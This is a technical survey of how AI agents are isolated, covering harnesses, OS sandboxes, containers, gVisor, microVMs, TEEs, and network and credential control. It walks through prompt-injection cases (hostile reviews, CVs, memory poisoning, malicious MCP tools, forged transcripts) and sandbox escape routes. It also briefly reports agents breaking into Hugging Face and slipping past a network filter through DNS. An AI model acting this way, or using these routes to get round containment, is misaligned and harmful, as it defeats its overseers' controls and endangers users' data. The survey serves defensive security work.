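# Running AI agents in isolated environments: runtime integrity, containment and compromised devices

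## The parts of an agent's runtime and the threats to them

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools to run commands, open files, fetch web pages and log in to services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only turns text into more text. A program around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. The agent's runtime consists of the harness, libraries, tools, operating system and hardware.

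An attacker who takes control of an agent gains the access people have given it. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that appeared in November 2025 and runs on its user's own machine, needs keys for a model service, credentials for the user's accounts and access to local files. Engineers respond by running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. They also use hardware features to let a remote party check which software a machine runs, or to keep the machine's operator from accessing the agent's memory. Each technique addresses part of three questions: where does the agent run, has anyone altered its runtime, and what can an attacker reach after taking it over? What the attacker can reach is the agent's reachable damage, which many sources call the blast radius.

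### One task, machine by machine

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who helps build Codex at OpenAI, traces a request through Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. A developer types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" on a laptop, where the harness runs as an ordinary program. The harness combines the request with general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and the name of the current folder, then sends everything over the network to OpenAI's server. The server arranges these pieces into the final prompt, which includes a system message that ranks above everything else. Control over the prompt is therefore split between the laptop, which determines the instructions and tool list, and the server, which determines the system message and the order of the opening items.

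The model runs on whichever machine the agent's configured address points to. Daniel Vaughan's *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (2026) lists three such addresses. Two belong to OpenAI, one for people who log in through ChatGPT and one for people who use an API key. The third points back to the laptop, for openly available models that run there. The model provider controls the machine in the first two cases, and the laptop's owner controls it in the third.

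The reply contains either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The laptop runs that command. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers no other tools. Users can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs and services, but these tools must enforce their own limits. Some run on the same laptop, and others run on servers that belong to somebody else.

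The harness appends the command's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again, because Codex keeps each request independent of the last. The text of any file the agent reads is therefore sent to the model's machine, and sent again at every later step until the harness shortens the conversation. The laptop's owner has no technical control over that copy. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a more tightly controlled agent runtime, excludes from its threat model how a model provider or tool server handles, forwards or retains data it has received.

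The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The edited file remains, usually with a good deal of saved state: transcripts from which a session can resume, and notes the agent keeps for later. This state is included in later prompts. In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, and the harness supplies the user's location from the agent's memory before the model generates any output.

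A hosted agent goes through the same steps on other people's machines. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The service keeps the harness, the sandbox and a session log separate. Anthropic had first put all three in a single container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. Code written by the model therefore ran beside the credentials, and to obtain them an attacker needed only hostile text that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out of the container and put the credentials where the generated code could not reach them.

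| Step | Agent on a laptop with a remote model | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Laptop, under its owner's control | User's device, then the provider's service |
| Prompt | Laptop, then the model provider's server | Provider's servers |
| Model's reply | Model provider's servers | Provider's servers |
| Tool call | Laptop, or the server of an outside tool | Sandbox apart from the harness, or the server of an outside tool |
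| Result | Laptop, then the model provider's server | Provider's servers |
| Saved state | Laptop's disk | Provider's session log |

"The provider" in the right-hand column often stands for several firms. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) lists five parties around a cloud agent: the cloud operator, the model provider, the agent provider (who supplies prompts and fine-tuned additions to the model), the tool providers and the user. In its example, a financial-compliance agent reads employee records, relies on a third party's model and queries a second agent, which calls a fraud-scoring service, and no single party can see or vouch for the whole chain.

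### What sits beneath the harness

The command that prints the README makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to read the file. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. It checks whether the user's account may read the file and, if so, returns the contents. Every program on the machine reaches files and the network through system calls, so they are a natural place to restrict an agent.

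By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's wishes or a sentence in a downloaded file, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default*. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, but the title is a metaphor, since the agent is an ordinary program to which the kernel applies the user's permissions. The researchers' criticism is that the agent has no lower level of privilege inside it for untrusted material. They compared agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged that 11 have a true equivalent and 65 are missing, most of them protections. They also ran experiments on 25 of the mechanisms in three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), because such verdicts involve judgement, and changed two verdicts as a result.

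Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study, reasoning that these products control their environment more tightly. The experiments of Li and colleagues weaken that assumption, because access checks in the three products were built into individual tools and did not cover the agent's process as a whole. If one tool forbids a file operation, another may still allow it. An operating-system sandbox avoids this gap for the processes it covers, because the kernel applies the same rule to each of them.

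In a data centre, another layer, the hypervisor, lies below the kernel. This software divides one physical computer into virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and keeps them apart. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines and never see the hypervisor. But the host (the machine and operating system on which the virtual machines run) has traditionally had unlimited access to the data in those virtual machines, according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation.

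Any security claim depends on components that the person making it assumes work correctly. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that a component's failure could invalidate the claim, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. If a developer claims that an agent on a laptop cannot read her private keys, the trusted computing base includes the kernel, the firmware that starts the machine and the processor. A smaller base has fewer places where a single flaw could invalidate the claim.

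Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help to establish that these components are the expected ones. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file yields a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a sound algorithm. A hash taken when software loads is called a measurement. A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer computes it with a secret key, anybody can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the message has changed. Hashes and signatures together allow remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed measurements to a distant party that judges them. A correct measurement only identifies the software. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed attestation,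 and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

### Two directions of protection

A sandbox protects the host and the outside world from the agent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the agent from its host by running it in hardware-protected memory that the host's operating system cannot read or alter. Reshetova and Bilbao describe two threat models that correspond to these two kinds of protection. In the older one, the attacker is a program or someone on the network, and the kernel can trust the hardware it runs on. The newer one adds the host as a possible attacker, so a guest kernel has to treat input from the host as suspect.

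One example shows why neither can replace the other. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes an agent that fetches product reviews from a website, summarises them and emails the summary to a named person. Suppose the agent runs on a rented server and one of the reviews contains an instruction telling the agent to email private files as well.

Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox with access only to the review site, the mail service and one empty folder. The instruction in the hostile review may still steer the model, but the agent cannot reach the private files. The server's operator, however, can read the agent's memory, including the mail password and the summary. If the same agent runs in a TEE instead, with access to the files and no sandbox, the operator can no longer read its memory. But the hostile review still arrives as normal input through a normal connection, and the agent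 mails the files. The hardware does not detect the theft, because the right software ran unaltered in protected memory. A remote check of the software's measurements would succeed both before and after the theft.

Duddu and colleagues find the same gap. In their comparison, conventional sandboxes block unauthorised system calls but neither keep the workload confidential nor produce evidence for outsiders. Earlier systems that run agents inside TEEs do both but do not check tool calls or system calls. They drew up the comparison to show what their own design adds, so it deserves some caution. Bodea and colleagues, who built a different system, also note that virtual machines that run as TEEs have no built-in sandboxing, so a compromised agent can reach whatever else shares the machine unless somebody adds barriers inside it.

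### Who or what might attack

The hostile review is a case of prompt injection, the attack that writers on agent security discuss most. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect injection, because the candidate never uses the system himself. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the prompt. Databases once ran data as commands in a similar way, and programmers fixed this by sending the two through separate channels. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists for language models, which have no separate category for instructions and only predict the next piece of text. He recommends planning for the worst case, as if the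 attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was compromised, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a risk where an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts at 0.5% each would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how small rates add up.

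The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. In the indirect attacks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the success rate against GPT-5.2 was 44.3% under OpenAI's own agent toolkit and 20.0% under OpenClaw. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 1.2% to 3.1% under OpenClaw. A success rate therefore describes a model and harness together, and a model's good score does not carry over to a new product. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences against such attacks, concludes that the studies show they partly reduce the risk, and adds that the studies use different agents, attacks and criteria for success.

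Attacks outside the laboratory are real but still crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of the public web for planted instructions by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Many of the instructions were pranks, but others were meant to steal keys, delete files or divert payments. Those that Google classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

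Hostile text can also outlast the session in which the agent reads it. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which a travel assistant stored hidden text from a web page as a fact and later recommended the attacker's fake booking service. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests such delayed attacks. The success rates above may therefore understate the danger for agents with long-term memory.

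A model can also misbehave without an attacker. Duddu and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of both unauthorised tool calls and unauthorised system calls. Filters for hostile text do not help in such cases because there is none to find. Limits on what the agent can reach still apply, but their designers have to guess what a capable model could do within them. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping credentials out of the sandbox altogether. A narrowly limited credential is safe only under an assumption about what Claude cannot do with it, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

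Malicious tools and dependencies don't have to manipulate the model, because they bring their own code. Add-ons for OpenClaw, known as skills, can include third-party programs, and marketplaces offer more than a million skills. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Chu describes a subtler case, in which an MCP server looks legitimate but hides instructions in its tool descriptions. Sandboxing the agent's shell does not contain tools that run outside the sandbox, as MCP tools do in Codex.

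On a rented server, other tenants are also a potential threat. Their code may run on the same physical machine, separated from the agent only by a shared kernel or hypervisor, and a flaw in that layer can give them access to the agent. Bodea and colleagues also consider threats between agents that work together on one task, and aim to protect each agent's state from its partners.

Malware on the user's device starts outside the sandbox, so the sandbox does not contain it. If it runs under the user's account, it can usually read the files and keys that the user can read, including the agent's settings and transcripts. It may also be able to steer the agent, since all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged record in a saved transcript as a message from the user. Malware that takes over the kernel runs beneath the sandbox and can disable it.

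The machine's operator has privileged access from the start. Bodea and colleagues assume an operator who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage, and who can read or change any unprotected memory and replay or forge messages. The operator need not be malicious. Reshetova and Bilbao want a "potentially misbehaving host" kept outside the trusted computing base mainly because it contains so much software that could go wrong. Who counts as the threat also depends on who needs the proof. Duddu and colleagues design for a case where a regulator wants proof of how a company's agent behaved and the company itself might cheat. Under every arrangement, the operator can still withhold processor time, memory and network capacity from the agent at any moment, because the host allocates them.

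## Isolation by operating systems and virtual machines

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent writes a short Python script and runs it in its workspace, the project folder. One line of the script opens a file outside that folder that contains the developer's private SSH key, which lets anyone who holds it log in to her servers. An injected instruction may have led the model to write that line, or the model may have made a mistake. The request looks the same either way, so a sandbox has to block it regardless of the cause.

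Without a sandbox, the request succeeds because the script runs under the account that owns the file. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a study of sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, sorts the ways of preventing this by whether the boundary lies in the kernel shared with the host, in the runtime of a programming language, or around a separate kernel. The boundary's position determines which software must be free of bugs to protect the key, and which mistakes expose the key even if that software works perfectly.

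### Restrictions on a single process

The lightest approach is to run the script as an ordinary process on the host and have the kernel apply extra rules to it. Linux has several mechanisms for this, but none is sufficient on its own.

Seccomp filters system calls. Before the script starts, its launcher gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs on every system call that the script or its child processes make. The filter can read the number that identifies the call and the call's numeric arguments. It cannot read a file name, because the script passes only the memory address where the name begins, and the filter cannot follow addresses. It could therefore block the opening of all files, which would stop Python from starting, but it cannot allow access to the workspace while refusing access to the key. Seccomp is mainly used to block system calls that the script does not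 need, because each one leads into kernel code that might contain a bug.

Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files by giving the kernel a list of folders and the operations to allow in each. From then on, the kernel checks each file against the list before opening it for that process, so the request for the key fails with a permission error. This doesn't require administrator rights, because the process only gives up access. It cannot lift the restrictions later, and its child processes inherit them. Files that the process opened beforehand stay open, though, so a launcher that doesn't close them can leave them available to the script.

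On macOS, Seatbelt works similarly. A launcher supplies a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel checks each request against it. The Linux launcher bubblewrap instead hides the key. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system, to build a file tree containing only the folders on its list. When the script tries to open the key, the kernel returns an error saying that the file doesn't exist.

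Such mechanisms are common on developers' machines. Prasakis classifies the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build as relying on the operating system or a language runtime. Among independent tools, nono uses Seatbelt and Landlock, and Fence uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap.

In all of these tools that rely on the operating system, the host's kernel decides whether to allow a request, and the script can call a large part of that same kernel. A kernel bug may therefore let the script escape the rules. Misconfiguration is a more common danger. If a build tool reports a missing file and the developer responds by giving the agent access to her whole home folder, the script can read the key stored there, even though every mechanism is working as designed.

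### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine Landlock and seccomp into one tool for developers' machines. An agent there may run a package installer, a test suite and several generated snippets within a minute, so it pays for a slow start many times over. Developers often lack free use of administrator rights. Nobody can write the ideal policy in advance either, because the agent decides what to run as it goes along. From these conditions Wang and Zheng derive five goals:

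- The sandbox needs no administrator (root) rights, no prepared namespaces and no cgroups, which are the kernel's own limits on memory and processor use.
- It starts in under 10 milliseconds and then runs at nearly normal speed.
- The program that launches it can observe system calls and adjust the policy while the code runs.
- A task can run in stages that have different restrictions and pass data to one another.
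- The user can preview changes to files, then keep or discard them.

Sandlock does not need root privileges because both Landlock and seccomp let an ordinary process restrict itself. It first creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules to itself and then installs the seccomp filter. The child waits until a supervisor in the parent process is ready before the script starts, so the entire script runs under supervision.

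In Sandlock, Wang and Zheng enforce each rule at the earliest point where it can be checked soundly. A user can specify before the script runs which folders it may read and write, which network ports it may use and which system calls it never needs, so Sandlock has the kernel enforce those rules. In the running example, the kernel's Landlock module denies the script access to the key.

Other decisions depend on details known only when the call is made, such as the destination of a network connection or the arguments of a new command. For these, the seccomp filter pauses the call and the kernel notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the child's behalf.

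Pausing calls creates a well-known hazard. Suppose the supervisor reads an argument from the script's memory, approves it and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the memory again, and another thread of the script may have changed the argument in the meantime. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Sandlock handles it differently for each type of call:

- For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the kernel never rereads the script's version.
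- For a new command, it freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments before it reads them.
- For file access, the supervisor does not judge the path at all and leaves the decision to Landlock, which has no such race.

If Sandlock cannot freeze the other threads, it denies the call. It also refuses to run on Linux kernels older than 6.12 rather than silently apply a weaker policy.

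A programmer can change the policy during a run by registering a function in Rust or Python. The supervisor calls this function at selected events and passes it the script's system call, the process that made the call and, for a new command, the command's arguments. The system call blocks until the function returns. The function can allow the call, refuse it, allow it and record it, or tighten the policy for the rest of the run.

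Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards may not. A fixed policy would have to allow access for the whole job. Sandlock can run a function when the test program starts that withdraws network access and blocks further folders without restarting anything. Wang and Zheng warn that a command's name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. A malicious package that acts during installation still has the wider permissions, because the function has not yet run.

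Splitting a task into stages can also limit what hostile code can use. In Wang and Zheng's example, one process reads a private data file and passes its contents to a second process, which converts the text to capitals but cannot open the file. Similarly, a stage without network access can read untrusted web pages, while network access is given only to a stage that never reads them. Sandlock does not control the data passed between stages, so a compromised stage can still pass on misleading data. Dividing a task this way may also be hard when a single step needs both private data and network access.

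To make changes reversible, Sandlock redirects the script's writes into a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. The script reads the layer and the original files as one merged set. When the script ends, the user can commit the layer or discard it. This works only for files, since no sandbox can take back data that the script has sent over the network.

The evidence that Sandlock confines code is still thin. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders or start too many processes, and Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten. The checks tested whether the rules work as written and included no attempts to break out. Python, `make`, Node.js and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng leave a systematic compatibility study for later.

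They acknowledge that without cgroups, the supervisor has to count the memory and processes that the script requests, which is adequate for buggy programs but weaker against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's resources. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

### Containers

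A container combines namespaces with an image, which is a complete Linux file tree with programs and libraries. A container engine such as Docker starts processes that see only that tree, their own list of processes and their own network interfaces. Cgroups limit how much memory and processor time these processes can use, but not which files they can open. When the script tries to open the developer's key, the kernel looks up the path in the container's tree and finds no file there.

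A container still uses the host's kernel. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. He argues that agents which execute generated code need more than a standard container, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape one. A container is more convenient than bubblewrap, since the agent can install software in its own file tree without touching the developer's, but it leaves the same large body of kernel code within an attacker's reach.

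Containers also have many settings that can undo the isolation without any bug. An operator can start a container with extra privileges, let it share the host's namespaces or mount one of the host's folders inside it. Podala Narasimha calls these the most direct paths to the host from a compromised pod, the unit of one or more containers that Kubernetes schedules. Kubernetes can also place an access token in a pod's file tree, where generated code could read it as an ordinary file. His example configuration therefore omits the token, makes the container's main file system read-only and runs the code without administrator rights. He has not yet measured how well the framework withstands attacks.

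### gVisor

gVisor, a project from Google, keeps the container's file tree but inserts a second kernel between the script and the host's. This second kernel is an ordinary program in user space, the less privileged processor mode in which applications run. It implements Linux system calls itself. The script's request to open the key goes to gVisor, which searches the container's tree and reports that the file does not exist. When the script opens a file that is there, gVisor obtains the contents from the host through a much narrower set of system calls.

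An attacker who exploits a bug in gVisor's kernel gains control of a confined process. To reach the rest of the host, the attacker usually needs a second flaw, in the small part of the shared host kernel that gVisor can still call.

gVisor's drawback is that it has to imitate Linux, and programs depend on small details of how Linux behaves. Wang and Zheng say this can cause problems for build tools, and Podala Narasimha notes that programs which make many system calls run more slowly. gVisor also doesn't protect against a bad configuration. If an operator mounts the folder with the key into the container, gVisor will serve the file like any other. AWS Labs' Kubernetes agent sandbox lets users choose between a standard tier and a gVisor tier.

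### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the script its own full kernel. When the script tries to read the key, this guest kernel searches a virtual disk that holds only the guest's files. Even if the script exploits a bug and takes full control of the guest kernel, it still has no way to name a file on the host. The kind of bug that lets an attacker escape a container therefore gives him control of only the virtual machine he was already in.

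The guest communicates with the host through requests to devices. To read from its disk, the guest kernel writes a request for numbered blocks into memory shared with the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that emulates the disk and the network card. To escape, an attacker who controls the guest needs a bug in that emulation or in the hypervisor. Traditional virtual machines emulate a long list of hardware, some of it decades old, whereas a microVM has only a few devices and so exposes less code to attack. Firecracker, developed by AWS, is the best-known microVM monitor. Kata Containers makes microVMs usable from Kubernetes by starting each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own guest kernel.

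Prasakis argues for microVMs on the grounds that the agent cannot reach the host's kernel without first escaping the monitor. That is slightly too strong for Linux hosts, where Firecracker relies on KVM, a hypervisor inside the host's kernel. The guest cannot make system calls to the host, but some of the host's kernel code still responds to the guest's actions, so isolation depends on that code being correct. Prasakis claims only that microVMs are stronger than containers. He leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt, because that depends on the threat model and on how well each product implements its design.

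Cloud providers have tried to shrink the code this boundary depends on. AWS describes the hypervisor in its Nitro System, the platform beneath its rented virtual machines, as deliberately minimised. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the company's work on formally verifying it, which means proving mathematically that code meets a specification. Such a proof is only as good as the specification, and the virtual machines still share a processor. Programs on one processor can sometimes infer each other's data from their effects on shared hardware such as caches. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, virtual machines of different customers never share the innermost caches for this reason. Anyone who runs many agents on a private server has to decide for themselves whether the agents may share those caches.

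#### Shared folders

The strong separation prevents a coding agent from seeing the project it is supposed to fix. Most tools solve this by mounting, which makes one of the host's folders appear inside the virtual machine. Prasakis found this common among the sandboxes he compared. The protection in his own threat model covers only the part of the host's file system that the user has not mounted. If the developer mounts her home folder, the guest kernel passes the request for the key to a file-sharing device, and the host returns the key without any component failing.

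The agent needs write access to the project's files, which may include a build script. If the developer later runs that script on her own machine, outside any virtual machine, the agent's changes run with her full permissions. She can prevent this by reviewing the changes first or by running the build in the sandbox as well.

People avoid sandboxes that are inconvenient to use. In an online survey by Prasakis, 68 of the 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in a sandbox. Sharing files was one of the difficulties. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own network, a start-up community and his university, and he treats the result as an informal signal.

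#### MicroVMs in the cloud

A hosted agent's harness and tools can run on different companies' infrastructure. In the setup described in AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic hosts the model and the agent's loop, while each tool call runs in a Firecracker microVM that the customer controls, for up to eight hours. The customer decides which software and network access the microVM has. In the running example, the script would find the customer's key only if the customer had put it in the microVM.

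Companies that run their own Kubernetes machines in the cloud usually rent virtual machines, and running a microVM inside one requires support for nested virtualization. The setup in an AWS guide to Kata Containers avoids this requirement by using bare-metal instances, which are whole physical servers without an AWS hypervisor.

In November 2026 the trade press reported another solution, AWS Nitro Sandboxes. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that each pod can have its own kernel in a small virtual machine, which runs beside the customer's rented virtual machine and uses that machine's processor and memory. Both run directly on the Nitro hypervisor, so neither is nested inside the other. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (InfoQ, 2026) identifies the small machines as Firecracker microVMs and lists some restrictions, including that a sandbox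 cannot use a graphics processor directly.

Vaughan-Nichols considers the product trustworthy because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record is good evidence that the hypervisor is trustworthy, but weaker evidence for the new software that starts the sandboxes and connects them to the customer's machine.

### WebAssembly and the need for a full Linux system

A language runtime can confine code without a separate kernel. WebAssembly, for example, is a compact instruction format for an imaginary processor. A runtime translates these instructions into those of the actual processor and adds checks that keep the program within its own block of memory. The program cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the surrounding application provides.

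If the application provides no function for opening files, the script has no way to request the key. The application usually provides one that is limited to certain folders, and the runtime rejects paths that lead outside them. The runtime's translator and these functions must be free of bugs, because the program runs inside an ordinary process on the host's kernel. A translator bug could let the program read or write that process's memory. A function that gives too much access would be a misconfiguration, much like a mounted home folder.

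This design is attractive for generated code, but it requires software compiled for WebAssembly. To run a project's existing tests, the agent in the example may need a shell, Git, a compiler and Python packages that contain machine code for Linux. The shell has to start other programs and connect them, and WebAssembly's standard system interface has no general equivalent for starting a process. Python can run as WebAssembly, but many of its packages must be rebuilt first, and the packages a project will require can't be known in advance.

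In InfoQ's *Cloudflare Sandboxes Reach General Availability, Giving AI Agents Persistent Isolated Environments* (2026), two members of Cloudflare's team describe the company's commercial sandbox as "a full development environment", with a terminal, a file system, background processes and an interpreter that keeps its state. Cloudflare mentions Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in its own announcement.

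Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, only two use a language runtime. Capsule uses WebAssembly, and pctx uses the V8 JavaScript engine together with containers. Neither offers the interactive shell that coding agents expect. Prasakis compiled the list to find tools similar to his own microVM sandbox, so it is weak evidence of how common language runtimes are among sandboxes on the market, but the lack of a shell is consistent with the runtimes' technical limits. WebAssembly is better suited to a small tool with a fixed job, such as converting files between formats.

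### The boundaries compared

| Boundary | Shared with the host | Compatibility | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | Kernel, processor and usually the installed programs | Runs the host's own tools once they can reach their temporary folders | Coding agents on a developer's machine |
| Container | Kernel and processor | Runs most Linux software that works with the host's kernel | Development environments and build jobs |
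| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and the processor | Runs much Linux software, with trouble where a program depends on unusual system calls | Generated code on Kubernetes |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | Hypervisor, imitated devices, processor and any mounted folder | Runs a full Linux system, though access to special hardware varies | Hosted agents that serve many customers |
| WebAssembly | Runtime, its process, kernel and processor | Runs only software compiled for it | Small tools with a fixed job |

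The large cloud companies isolate agents in different ways. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare runs agents' code in containers and lighter tasks in V8, Google uses gVisor, Microsoft's Azure uses microVMs on its Hyper-V hypervisor, and AWS uses Firecracker. InfoQ calls a separate virtual machine a materially stronger boundary than a container. This is true for kernel bugs, because a container shares the host's kernel while a microVM runs its own, but a microVM offers no extra protection if the user has mounted the wrong folder.

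All of these boundaries also check access to each resource separately. In *AgenticOS*, a proposal for a new kind of operating system, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that permitted operations can combine to do something the user never authorised. An agent that is allowed to read internal data, summarise it and write a report can leak the data without breaking any rule. In the running example, a stricter sandbox stops the script from reaching the key but not from misusing the project files, which it is allowed to open.

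### Why all of them presuppose an honest host

The host runs the software that enforces each boundary. Its kernel stores the Landlock rules, applies the seccomp filter and maintains the namespaces. gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly runtimes are programs running on the host. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can therefore switch off any of these protections.

Sandbox designers state this assumption openly. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the Sandlock supervisor and the agent's own runtime, and exclude attackers who already have privileged access to the machine. Podala Narasimha trusts each machine's kernel and container runtime, and the Kubernetes software that manages them. Prasakis defines the boundary between the sandbox and the host as one-way protection of the host from the agent. Even Zhao and colleagues, who want to replace much of the operating system, assume that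 the processor's isolation features work and that a minimal kernel beneath the agent is trustworthy.

Evidence that a sandbox is working also depends on the host being honest. When the kernel refuses to let a sandboxed script open a key file, the script receives an error and the host may log the event. A dishonest host can produce the same error and log entry without enforcing anything. A remote customer who rents the sandbox cannot tell the difference by running tests inside it, because the host controls every response the tests receive.

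With Nitro Sandboxes, a provider can move this dependence to a lower layer. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes two modes. The isolated mode treats the customer's rented machine as trusted and the code in the sandbox as untrusted. The confidential mode also keeps the agent's memory from that machine's administrators, and it can withhold decryption keys until the hypervisor has produced proof of what code is inside. The trusted computing base for the memory's secrecy then excludes the customer's administrators but still includes AWS, because its hypervisor enforces the separation and produces the proof.

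## Control of network access, files and credentials

The boundaries in the previous section protect what lies outside them, but not a credential that the developer has put inside for the agent to use. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandboxes for the security firm Pillar. They conclude that a microVM holding keys to an AWS account is not meaningfully safer than a container holding the same keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can send the keys to their own computer and use the account from there, without escaping from the microVM or the container.

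Most such keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. An agent that holds one can therefore both use it and reveal it, as *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks nevertheless tell developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables, which are named values that programs receive when they start. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials. All of another agent's credentials were in a file that any program on its machine could read.

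### The path of an outbound request

Suppose the developer's agent needs to read a project's open issues on GitHub. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM and controls egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

The microVM has no network card. A small program inside it passes the agent's requests over a private channel to a proxy on the host, which makes the connections. Hostile code that ignores the proxy setting has no other route to the network. Podala Narasimha gets a similar effect on Kubernetes with rules that deny all traffic except name lookups, a gateway and the model's address. *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposed runtime for coding agents, uses a network namespace to cut Linux sandboxes off from the network. It gives each sandbox a random token for its own proxy, so one agent cannot use another's access.

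The proxy in Tracekit Box finds "api.github.com" on its list of permitted hosts and looks up the address. A lookup can leak data because the Domain Name System (DNS) usually sends the query to a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive whatever an agent encodes in the names it looks up under that domain. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. The agent in Tracekit Box cannot make lookups, and the proxy looks up an unlisted name only after the request has passed the approval steps below.

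A harmless-looking domain name may resolve to a machine on the company's private network or to the cloud's metadata service, where rented machines can often obtain credentials. The proxy therefore checks the address each lookup returns and refuses these destinations, even when the name is on the allowlist. If the address passes, the proxy connects to it without looking up the name again, because a second lookup could return a different address.

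Simpler filters list IP addresses instead of domain names. Maiti found that these lists need regular updates because large services change their addresses. Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on domain names for the same reason.

Before connecting, the proxy requests permission from a signer, a separate program on the host that applies a set of rules and signs a record of each decision. If GitHub were not on the list, the request would also wait up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

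Checking only a web request's destination is often too coarse, because the request also has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting, and a path that identifies what it acts on. *Aegis OS* gives the example of an agent with a GitHub token that works only at api.github.com. Code running in the sandbox can still use that token to publish a private repository's contents, because reading issues and creating a public post go through the same host.

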